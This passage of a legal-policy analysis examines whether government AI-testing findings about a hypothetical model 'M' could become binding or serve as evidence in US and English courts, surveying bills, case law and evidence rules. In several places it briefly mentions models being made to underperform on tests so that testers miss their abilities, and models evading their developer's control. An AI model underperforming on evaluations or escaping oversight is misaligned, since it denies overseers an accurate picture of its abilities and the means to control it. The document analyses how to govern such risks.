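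Several governments, legislators and companies have taken this view of the institutes, or a similar one. DSIT said in 2023 that the UK institute was not a regulator. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers work voluntarily with a redesigned US institute and get relief from state AI laws in return. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, want CAISI to develop voluntary standards with companies. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) quotes Cantwell as saying their bill "brings together private sector and government experts" to write standards and conduct testing. By October, however, she was urging the administration to make independent testing mandatory.

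Under an American aviation scheme built on this idea, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots had been reluctant to report mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences.

But the aviation agency can still ground an aircraft. The example supports separating those who collect information from those who punish, so it is a better argument for keeping CAISI out of enforcement than for having no enforcement. Congress could let CAISI test M and have a different official decide how to respond. M's developer would probably still be somewhat less candid, since it would know the report was going to that official.

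Compulsion works less well for AI than for medicines, another example its supporters can cite. A drug company hands over its trial results because it cannot sell the drug otherwise, so regulators don't need its goodwill. But an AI developer could give testers a version of M that it had trained to do badly at research tasks, or withhold the tools that M normally uses, and the testers might not notice. A statute could make this a crime, but it would be hard to detect without help from somebody inside the company.

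### Immature tests and ageing thresholds

In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He gave this as a reason to set up an institute before regulating. Apollo Research, a London organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, made a narrower argument in early 2024. It argued that testing had to become a more rigorous science before anyone based high-stakes decisions on it, and noted that small changes in a prompt's wording could greatly change a model's score.

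In the UK institute's tests, Mythos Preview completed one simulated cyberattack in some attempts and failed in others. Nobody currently needs to decide whether this means that it "can" carry out the attack, but a court applying a statute would, and it would need a pass mark to do so. Results also depend on how much computing power the testers can afford and how good their tools are, so M might fail CAISI's test and pass the same test at its developer's offices on the same day.

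The argument is weaker against temporary orders than against permanent ones. Governments often act on uncertain evidence, and legislators can allow for mistakes by making orders expire or putting the burden of proof on the official. Officials also face uncertainty when findings are advisory. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak whose importance was disputed, and he did not have to tell Anthropic how sure he was.

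Thresholds in a statute can also become outdated. Many proposed laws, and some existing ones, use the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of its potential danger. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for this. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a similar point that September when he vetoed a state bill on the largest models. He thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

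A threshold based on ability avoids this problem but has its own. A research engineer in 2028 may mostly supervise AI systems, and it would then be unclear what M has to do to match the engineer's work. Within a few months, the UK institute had to revise its estimate of how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing, and Parliament usually takes longer than that to pass a controversial Act.

Legislators usually keep a law's details current by writing a general test and letting an official fill in and update the details. This gives the official more power and developers more reason to lobby the official. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a threshold on automated AI research, because any list of tasks that Congress wrote into a statute would probably be obsolete before the first case.

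### Bills that would establish CAISI

Senators first tried to establish the US centre by statute in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. Senators Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026. It would establish CAISI at NIST to write voluntary guidelines, benchmarks and evaluations, and would create testing facilities with the national laboratories. The bill has not become law. Even if it did, a CAISI finding that M had crossed a threshold would impose no new duties on M's developer.

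A House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has made more progress. The House Science Committee voted for it unanimously in late June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish the centre within NIST, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and appoint a director. Developers would take part in testing through voluntary agreements, so M's developer could still refuse. The director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which might give CAISI more say the next time officials consider restricting a model.

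The bill contains a kind of capability threshold. CAISI would have 180 days to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" that identified the capabilities a system must have to qualify, and could update the definition later. Those capabilities could presumably include the ability to do AI research. However, meeting the definition would mainly make M a subject for voluntary testing and standards, and would not oblige its developer to do anything.

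The bill would give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" and the Secretary no new enforcement authority. A confidentiality clause could even make a finding less useful to other officials than it is now, because it would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a developer's related activities with information the developer gave CAISI.

Suppose that M's developer lends M to CAISI, CAISI finds that M can do a research engineer's work, and the Secretary restricts exports of M the next day. The developer could argue that the Secretary had used the company's information to regulate it. The Secretary might answer that the developer supplied only a model and that CAISI produced the finding. It is unclear who would win. The clause would not protect a developer whose open-weight model CAISI had downloaded, so it could leave a company that cooperated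 better protected than one that did not, which the bill's sponsors may well have intended.

The bill's main benefit is stability. Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would help insulate it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. This could also help it recruit. But the new section would expire five years after it became law.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, twice its 2026 appropriation, though Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that limits how much new spending such a bill can authorise. The bill would also let the Secretary study whether to move CAISI out of NIST and what further authority it should have. Transformer describes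 the bill as calling for this study, but the text uses the word "may", so the Secretary could choose not to do it.

By mid-September the bill had stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

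### Outside auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a larger role for CAISI in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years and would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. A developer with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The auditor would report to CAISI on whether the developer was following its own published safety plan and whether the plan was good enough.

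The developer would not have to take the auditor's advice, but it would have to describe the actions it had taken in response, "if any". CAISI could demand an extra audit, for example after a serious incident. It could also refer matters to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

This would indirectly give a finding about M more legal significance than it has now. The draft would require large developers to write a safety plan with risk thresholds and to follow it. If M's developer had promised in its plan to stop using any model that could automate AI research, continuing to use M would break the plan and therefore the law. A finding that M had this ability would be important evidence of the violation. But the developer would choose its own thresholds, subject to any regulations from the Commerce Department. It could also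 weaken its promise before testing M, as long as it published the new plan and a justification within 30 days.

Auditors who depend on developers for their fees may be reluctant to give them bad news. The draft would have CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest, but the developer would still hire its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse accredit auditors and assign them to audits. It supports using private auditors on the grounds that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. If this argument is right, it is also a reason to be wary of making CAISI's findings binding, since CAISI has never been independent of the Commerce Department.

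Reactions to the draft largely concerned another provision, which would have stopped states from enforcing many of their own AI laws for three years. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that it turned the floor for state legislation into a ceiling, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A commission of House Democrats said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Jason Oxman, who runs the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed its provisions on research and international standards. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In Transformer's view, the provision on state laws had all but ended the draft's chances in this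 Congress. Its sponsors turned to passing parts of it separately.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

One of those parts is much closer to a binding scheme. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte said that it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

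According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the facts, would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

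The power over internal use matters most for M, because an export order would not reach it.

Under the bill, the Secretary would make the finding, and Trahan's summary does not mention CAISI. The bill gives the technical work to licensed auditors, who would have 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary if they decided that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would then consider an order but would not have to make one. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors. CAISI could still send the Secretary its own report on M, with the same status as such a report has now.

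A declaration that M could do a research engineer's work would also fall well short of the legal test. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. AI research is not on this list, so the Secretary would need evidence that M, or perhaps a model it was helping to build, was likely to escape control and cause harm on that scale, and that the risk was present or impending.

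Critics of fixed thresholds would dislike the one in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that figure by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to build a model as capable as M with a tenth of the computing power, the new model might fall outside the law, and only Congress could change the law to cover it.

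Developers would also benefit. According to the summary, the new power would be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not avoid the hearing and time limits by sending another private letter on the same grounds. The Secretary might still be able to send a letter citing a different danger, such as foreign military intelligence, and the department's lawyers would have an incentive to describe the danger that way.

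LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had hoped for a committee vote that month and wanted to add language on containing AI systems. He was responding to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

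Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a different route to compulsory testing. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the Energy Department run the tests instead of CAISI. Developers of models above a certain level of computing power would have to take part before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A developer that cooperated fully and got an alarming result could apparently still release the model, unless Congress later passed a stronger law. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would go further and prohibit some systems.

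The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and start from the beginning. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, and that "some scary thing" might then prompt sudden interest in strengthening CAISI.

### British promises since 2024

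The British government has promised more than these American bills would give CAISI, but has not legislated. The Labour Party promised in its manifesto for the July 2024 election to introduce binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's programme, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not include an AI bill.

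Peter Kyle was more specific in November 2024, when he said that the government would legislate within about a year to turn developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties. He also planned to make the institute an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. The first change would probably have given the institute a right to test M. The second would have given it a firmer legal status, and perhaps the ability to sign contracts and bring court cases in its own name. Neither would have made its findings binding, because M's developer could have allowed the testing, as required, and then ignored the result.

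Ministers did not introduce the bill. They put it off in early 2025, reportedly in part to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament. He moved to another department in September without introducing it.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, proposed his own bill to create an AI Authority. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the election. He reintroduced it in March 2025, and it has not become law. The Authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in their powers, so the bill would not give the institute's findings legal force either.

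Ministers in Andy Burnham's government have sounded more willing to legislate since the institute's alarming tests in July 2026, but they have not revived Kyle's plan in full. Their most concrete proposal is the new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which could make testing compulsory for some developers. If the clause passes, Britain could have a power to test models before it has a statutory institute. This order may make sense, because a right of access would change what the institute could find out about M, while a statutory footing alone would mostly change which body formally issued the report.

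### What a binding scheme would need

A law that made findings binding would need five parts: a defined threshold, a power to obtain evidence, a named decision-maker, a stated consequence and an appeal. The FRONTIER Act has a version of all five, although its threshold is a level of risk rather than ability. The bill to establish CAISI defines the systems to test but contains little else that such a law would need.

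"Can do a research engineer's work unaided" is too vague to be a legal threshold. A developer would want to know which kinds of task count, how many M has to complete, how long it has and how much computing power it may use. An Act could define the ability in general terms and require officials to publish these details before they tested any model. Officials would have to keep some of the test tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or not.

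The testers would need the version of M that the developer's own staff use, along with the developer's records. A laboratory test can only estimate how much research M could do, whereas the records might show how much it is already doing and how often a human has to step in. A power limited to publicly released models would not cover M if the developer kept it for internal use. Many developers would hand over the model and records voluntarily, but the developer with the most to hide might not.

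Legislators would then have to choose whether the institute or a minister decides. If the institute's declaration took effect at once, like the vehicle examiner's notice, or a minister had to act on it, the institute would in practice be making the decision. If the minister could choose whether to act, as under the FRONTIER Act, the finding would remain evidence for the minister to consider.

British climate law offers a useful compromise. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body established by statute, recommends limits on the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Ministers can set a different limit, but they must publish their reasons. A similar duty would leave the decision about M with an elected politician, while making it embarrassing to ignore a finding quietly. It would not satisfy people who expect ministers to give in to the companies, since a minister could still give in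 and publish bad reasons for doing so.

The legal consequence of a finding should fit the danger. A ban on selling M, for example, would do little about automated AI research. A law could first require M's developer to report how it uses M, then impose the more severe duty to stop using M to build other models if the developer's safeguards proved inadequate. The law would also have to explain how that restriction ends. Otherwise the developer might fix every problem the institute had identified and still be barred from using M to build other models.

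Finally, the developer would need to be able to challenge both the test and the order before someone who was responsible for neither. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Legislators would also need to decide whether the order stays in force during an appeal. If it were suspended, the developer could use M to build its successor in the months before judgment. If it stayed in force, the developer could lose those months of research to a mistaken finding. Wrongly keeping the order in force is easier to repair than wrongly suspending it, particularly if the order expires after 45 or 90 days, because the developer can restart its research but nobody can easily undo what M has already helped to build.

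## Whether courts would review a finding or accept it as evidence

M's developer might ask a court to set aside the finding that M can do a research engineer's work unaided, or someone suing the developer might offer the finding as evidence. No court seems to have ruled on either question for a finding by either body. Lawyers would have to argue from cases about endangered fish, tobacco smoke, company takeovers and air crashes, so any conclusion about M is an inference from those cases.

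### When an American court can set aside a finding

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a federal agency's "final agency action" ask a court to set it aside. Under the usual test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a draft or a tentative view doesn't count. It must also settle someone's rights or obligations, or have some other legal consequence.

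In *Bennett*, a document that was formally only advice passed the test. The Bureau of Reclamation, which ran an irrigation project in Oregon and California, consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service about two endangered species of fish. The Service replied in a "biological opinion" that the project was likely to jeopardise the fish, and proposed minimum water levels for two reservoirs. The Bureau said it would comply. Irrigation districts and ranchers who expected to get less water sued the Service.

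Government lawyers argued that the Bureau did not have to follow the opinion. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, accepted that the Bureau was "technically free to disregard" it, but only at its own peril. The opinion came with a statement that worked as a permit, allowing the Bureau's staff to harm some of the fish lawfully if the Bureau kept to the Service's conditions. If it ignored them, anyone who knowingly harmed the fish risked fines and up to a year in prison. The ranchers could challenge the opinion because it had changed the Bureau's legal position.

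They could do so without waiting for the Bureau to act on it. In *Dow Agrosciences v. National Marine Fisheries* (2011), the federal appeals court for Maryland and four nearby states later applied the same rule to insecticides, letting manufacturers challenge a biological opinion before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used it to decide whether their products could stay on the market.

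A technical determination can also be final because it denies someone legal protection. The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) let a peat-mining company challenge the Army Corps of Engineers' determination that the company's land contained federally protected waters. The Corps had not ordered the company to do anything, but a determination that the land contained no such waters would have protected the company from government enforcement for five years.

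If CAISI published a declaration about M as a settled conclusion, it would probably pass the first part of the test. It would fail the second part today, because M's developer would not lose a permit or legal protection, and nobody could penalise the developer for ignoring the declaration.

### The report on second-hand smoke

The closest precedent for CAISI is probably *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit decided in 2002. In January 1993 the EPA published a report that classed second-hand smoke as a known human carcinogen, responsible for about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Tobacco companies sued, and in 1998 a trial judge struck out six chapters of the report after finding that the EPA had unlawfully kept their industry off an advisory committee.

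The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the EPA had broken the law. No one disputed that the report was the EPA's final position, but it imposed no legal duty on anyone. Congress had told the EPA to research indoor air and had forbidden it to regulate under the same Act. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property, had relied partly on the report when it banned smoking in its vehicles. The judges said that the ban was that agency's own decision, and that private groups that restricted smoking had also made their own decisions.

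They also worried that a different ruling would let people sue over almost anything the government published. They admitted that the report had "great" practical consequences and affected thousands of livelihoods, but thought critics should take their complaints to politicians.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the tobacco companies, argued that a government designation of this kind can severely damage a business and that the business should be able to challenge it. A declaration about M could frighten customers and investors the day CAISI published it. Even so, courts have fairly consistently declined to review such statements. In 1988 the appeals court in Washington refused to review a government guide that recommended some asbestos respirators over others, much as CAISI compares models. In 2024 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit dismissed a challenge by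 the chemical company Chemours to an EPA health advisory about one of its chemicals in drinking water.

*Flue-Cured Tobacco* binds federal trial courts in Maryland, where NIST has its headquarters, but a developer could probably sue in Washington instead. The developer could point out that NIST's statutes, unlike the one in *Flue-Cured Tobacco*, contain no general ban on regulating. That would not help much, because the developer would still have to identify a legal consequence of the finding. The House bill to establish CAISI would remove this argument by denying CAISI's director any regulatory authority.

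The result would change if Congress required developers to suspend any model that CAISI found to have crossed a threshold. Such a finding would easily pass the *Bennett* test. Similarly, a company could probably challenge NIST's refusal to validate its encryption product, because federal agencies would then have to avoid the product.

If a law only required the Secretary of Commerce to give reasons for rejecting a CAISI finding, it would be harder to predict whether courts would review the finding. The Bureau in *Bennett* also had to explain any disagreement with the Service, but Justice Scalia put more weight on the permit and the penalties. The Congressional Research Service has noted that lower courts describe the *Bennett* test differently, which adds to the uncertainty.

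An American developer can challenge a finding in court from roughly the point when it starts to bind someone. Before then, the developer can ask NIST for a correction, because the Information Quality Act requires agencies to have a procedure for correcting what they publish. But in 2006 the Fourth Circuit rejected a salt industry group's attempt to enforce the Act in court against official claims about salt and blood pressure.

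### Findings sent to the president

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, might give its finding to the White House and not publish it. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) also concerned a Commerce Department report to the president. After the 1990 census, the Secretary of Commerce sent the president each state's population. Massachusetts lost a House seat and objected to how the Secretary had counted federal employees overseas. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the report was not final, and so not reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the number of seats depended on the president's later statement to Congress and the president did not have to adopt the Secretary's figures.

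Massachusetts could not use the Administrative Procedure Act against the president's statement either, because the president is not an "agency". The court extended this reasoning in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a case about closing military bases. It held that an official commission's recommendations were not final, even though the president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole.

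If the president restricted M after reading a CAISI report, the developer could probably not use the Act to challenge the report or the president's decision. It could sue the official who carried out the decision, as the steel companies sued Secretary Sawyer in 1952, and argue that the president had no power to make it. That argument would rest on the Constitution and the statutes, so the court might never consider whether CAISI's tests were accurate.

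### Orders under export law

An export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would pass the *Bennett* test, because it newly restricts what a company may do. But Congress has removed the usual way to challenge such an order in court. Section 4821 of title 50 in the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts "functions exercised under" the main export control statute from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to consult the public on new rules and the whole chapter on judicial review. Courts normally use that chapter to set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The two exceptions concern penalty proceedings, not licence requirements. According to the National Academies, the 1979 export law had a similar exemption.

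A developer could probably still claim that officials had restricted its model to punish it for its opinions, because courts are very reluctant to read a statute as blocking claims under the Constitution. The developer could probably also claim that officials had exceeded their powers under the export statute, but this is difficult.

In 2020, for instance, the Commerce Department put a textile company in Xinjiang on its list of restricted foreign buyers because of alleged forced labour. The company argued that the statute did not allow listings for human rights reasons. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the appeals court in Washington held that the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and would instead have to show an obvious breach of a clear statutory limit. The court thought the company was unlikely to succeed. Legion LegalTech, which sued in Washington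 over the Anthropic order, would probably have had to meet the same standard.

A developer that thought CAISI had misjudged M would have almost no way to challenge the finding in court. Section 4821 would shield the order from review. It would probably not shield CAISI's finding, because CAISI tests models under NIST's statutes, but the finding would not be final agency action, which courts generally require before they review an agency's work. The developer could disobey the order and dispute its validity if prosecuted. Few executives would try this, since a wilful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

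Anthropic's challenge in California to its designation as a supply-chain risk went differently because the judge could examine the government's records. If officials can choose among several powers after a finding, their choice may decide whether a judge looks at the evidence.

### Judicial review in England

English courts put less emphasis on legal consequences. The leading case on bodies without statutory powers is the Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987). The panel supervised company takeovers under a code it had written. Datafin and Norton Opax were competing to buy a printing company. Datafin complained that Norton Opax had broken the code by acting together with the Kuwait Investment Office, and the panel rejected the complaint.

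Datafin lost its case, but the court held that it could review the panel's decisions. The government had built its regulation of takeovers around the panel, and other bodies with legal powers could punish people the panel censured. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, suggested that review perhaps required only that a body's work have a "public element" and that its power not come solely from the consent of the people it judged.

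He also relied on a 1967 case about a board that compensated victims of crime and had no statutory basis. Lord Justice Diplock said in that case that a court could review a determination that was "merely one step in a process" leading to a change in someone's rights, even if officials had discretion over the last step. A finding about M fits this description quite well if a minister might act on it.

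The UK institute belongs to a government department, so its public character is more obvious than the panel's. Its role comes from ministers, and not every test needs a developer's agreement. Both facts would weaken a government argument that developers agree to the tests. A court would probably accept that it could review a finding, but some doubt remains because the legal test is vague. Administrative Law Matters' *Datafin Redux* quotes a later judgment that called it "very broad, not to say question-begging".

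An English judge might therefore hear a developer's complaint about a finding when an American judge would refuse to. But the developer would probably lose if its only argument was that it disagreed with the science. Judges do not repeat technical tests, and they largely defer to expert bodies unless the conclusion is irrational, for example because the institute tested the wrong model.

A complaint about unfair procedure would be more likely to succeed. In *Re Pergamon Press* (1970), government inspectors were investigating one of Robert Maxwell's companies, and its directors refused to answer questions without assurances about how the inspectors would treat them. Lord Denning noted that the inspectors' report would decide nothing in law, but could ruin people and lead to prosecutions. The inspectors therefore had to tell people the substance of any criticism of them and let them answer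 it. In a later case brought by Maxwell, the Court of Appeal held that inspectors did not also have to show people their provisional conclusions.

How much fairness requires would depend on what the institute planned to say. A statement that M can do excellent research is hardly a criticism, and some developers would welcome it. If the institute planned to say that the developer had concealed test results, it would need to put the allegation to the company first, though it might be able to give very short notice if the danger was urgent.

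A developer that won on fairness might still not get the finding set aside. Since 2015 English courts have generally had to refuse a remedy when it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the mistake. The institute could argue that the developer's comments would not have changed M's test scores. In *Datafin*, Sir John Donaldson thought that courts should usually let the panel's decisions stand during a takeover and, if necessary, correct the law afterwards for future cases. He was concerned about the speed of financial markets, but a judge might take the same approach to a finding on a model that its developer will replace within months.

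### Challenging the minister's decision

A court would more readily review a minister's action based on the finding than the finding itself. A judge may consider a challenge to the finding premature until the minister acts, because the minister might do nothing. A ministerial order has a definite legal effect, and the Act that authorises it usually contains tests, such as necessity and proportionality, that a judge can apply.

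The developer could use the flaws in the finding to challenge the order. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, the Law Lords held that ministers must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Suppose the institute had given M powerful tools that the developer never provides, and the minister had not asked about this. The developer could argue that the minister had failed to make a basic enquiry. It would be much harder to challenge an American export order over the same mistake.

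A challenge is still unlikely to succeed where national security is involved. LetterOne, an investment firm with Russian founders, was the first company to challenge an order under the National Security and Investment Act, after ministers told it to sell a British broadband business. The High Court examined the decision but gave ministers wide latitude in judging the security risk, and it dismissed the claim in 2024. A developer challenging an order under the Act would normally have only 28 days to start a claim.

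### Findings as evidence in American courts

Suppose agents running on M break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues M's developer. Months earlier, CAISI had sent the developer a report that M could do this kind of thing. The hospital could fairly easily use the report to show that the developer had been warned. To use it as proof that M had this ability, the hospital would have to overcome the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true.

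The public records exception in Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) allows courts in civil cases to admit factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless the sources or other circumstances suggest that the findings are untrustworthy. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether this exception covered an investigator's conclusions as well as the facts.

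The case concerned a Navy training plane that crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing an instructor and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer and blamed a loss of engine power. The manufacturer offered a Navy investigator's report as evidence. The investigator thought it almost impossible to determine exactly what had happened but gave pilot error as the most probable cause. The court held that a judge could admit this conclusion because it was based on facts and the trial judge had found the report trustworthy. The spouses could still offer evidence against it.

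The justices listed four factors that may help a judge assess trustworthiness: how promptly the officials investigated, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they might have been biased because they expected a lawsuit. They cited an earlier case in which a judge excluded a similar Navy report because the investigator was inexperienced in a very complex field.

CAISI's report would have a good chance of being admitted under this rule, because Congress has authorised NIST to test AI systems and CAISI's staff are specialists. The developer might reply that CAISI had held no hearing, had tested an older version of M, or had written the report during a political fight with the company. If the tasks were classified, the developer could add that nobody outside government could check the results. These arguments might persuade a judge to exclude the report, or a jury to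 give it little weight.

A court would also be more likely to admit "M completed 14 of the 20 intrusions" than "M's developer was negligent", because the justices left open whether the rule covers legal conclusions. Courts have excluded preliminary opinions by agency staff, so they might exclude a tester's email expressing concern. The hospital would also need a finding about the relevant ability, since the declaration that M can do a research engineer's work is only weak evidence that M can break into a hospital's computer systems.

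The exception lets a criminal defendant offer an official finding against the government, but it does not let prosecutors offer one against a defendant. If a developer were tried for wilfully defying an order under the proposed FRONTIER Act, for example, prosecutors would probably have to call CAISI's testers as witnesses, and the defence could cross-examine them.

Congress has set a different rule for civilian air crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and determines their probable cause, but a federal statute bars the use of the Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages arising from the accident. Lawyers can still use its investigators' separate factual reports. The report in *Beech* came from the Navy, not the Board, so the manufacturer could use the report's conclusion about pilot error.

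No such statute protects CAISI's findings, and the confidentiality clause in the House bill concerns regulators, not private lawsuits. A bar like the Board's might encourage candour, but it would also deprive people harmed by an AI system of some of the best evidence, since they usually can't run such tests themselves.

### Findings as evidence in English courts

English law starts from a stricter rule, which dates from *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943). A driver had been convicted of careless driving after a collision, and the other side wanted to use the conviction to prove negligence in a civil claim. The Court of Appeal refused to admit it, because the civil judge had to decide the case on the evidence in the civil trial and another court's opinion was irrelevant. In 1968 Parliament allowed criminal convictions as evidence in civil cases, but the rule still keeps out many findings by judges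 and inquiries.

In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the *Hollington* rule covered reports by technical investigators. Orlando Rogers died in May 2011 when a Tiger Moth biplane crashed. His mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, and relied on a report by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is part of the Department for Transport. Hoyle argued that *Hollington* made the report inadmissible and that its opinions did not comply with the court rules on expert evidence.

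Hoyle lost in the High Court and on appeal. According to the law firm HFW, the court reasoned that the investigators had not been judging a dispute. The claimants' solicitors, Stewarts Law, recorded that Mr Justice Leggatt treated the investigators' opinions as admissible if they came from "qualified experts on subjects involving special expertise". The Court of Appeal approved his explanation. The rules on expert evidence did not exclude these opinions, because those rules concern experts whom the parties instruct for a case. The report did not name its authors or quote witnesses word for word, but this affected only how much weight a judge should give it.

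The ruling applies beyond aviation. Sheehan (2014), who represented the Transport Secretary in the appeal, wrote in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* that both issues could arise in any area of civil practice. A report by the UK institute looks similar in the relevant ways to the one in that case. The institute's staff are government specialists who run tests and give opinions on the results. They do not judge disputes between a developer and anyone else. An English court would therefore probably admit their finding that M could break into a network, but would decide for itself whether the developer had been negligent.

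Suppose M's developer challenged a minister's order, and a judge who had heard both sides concluded that M was dangerous. Under *Hollington*, the hospital probably could not use that conclusion in its own lawsuit to prove that M was dangerous. Oddly, it could use the institute's report, even if the institute had written it without hearing from the developer.

The judge would still have reasons to be careful with the report. Air accident investigators can summon witnesses and inspect wreckage, and regulations require them to give a person 28 days to comment before they publish anything likely to harm that person's reputation. The institute has no such powers or procedure, and it may have to keep its test tasks secret. A developer that could not see the tasks could fairly complain that it had no way to test the evidence against it.

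Admitting these reports may also discourage people from helping investigators. After *Rogers*, the law firm CMS wondered how the ruling would affect witnesses' willingness to come forward to the air accident branch, even though the branch can compel them to answer questions. The concern is greater for the institute because it depends on voluntary cooperation.

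## Whether automated AI research would trigger any existing law

Suppose that CAISI and the UK institute both announce that an unreleased AI model, M, can do a research engineer's work unaided. M's developer, an American company with an office in London, already uses M to write code and run experiments for its next model. Neither announcement would immediately change the developer's legal duties in either country. The announcements could matter later, because California can penalise a large developer for breaking some of its promises about its models.

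### Powers written for other dangers

An official who wanted to restrict M on the Tuesday would have to show what harm was likely to follow from its ability to automate AI research. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is for hacking ability, Lutnick's June export order rested on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and British ministers mostly need a change of ownership, a suspicious customer or an approaching emergency before they can act.

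The usual argument about harm is that a developer can run thousands of copies of M at once, so it can do far more research than its human staff could. Better models then arrive sooner, and some of them can help build weapons or break into networks, or can evade their developer's control. Safety testing falls behind because it still takes people and time. On this argument, officials should restrict M because it may be too late by the time the next model arrives.

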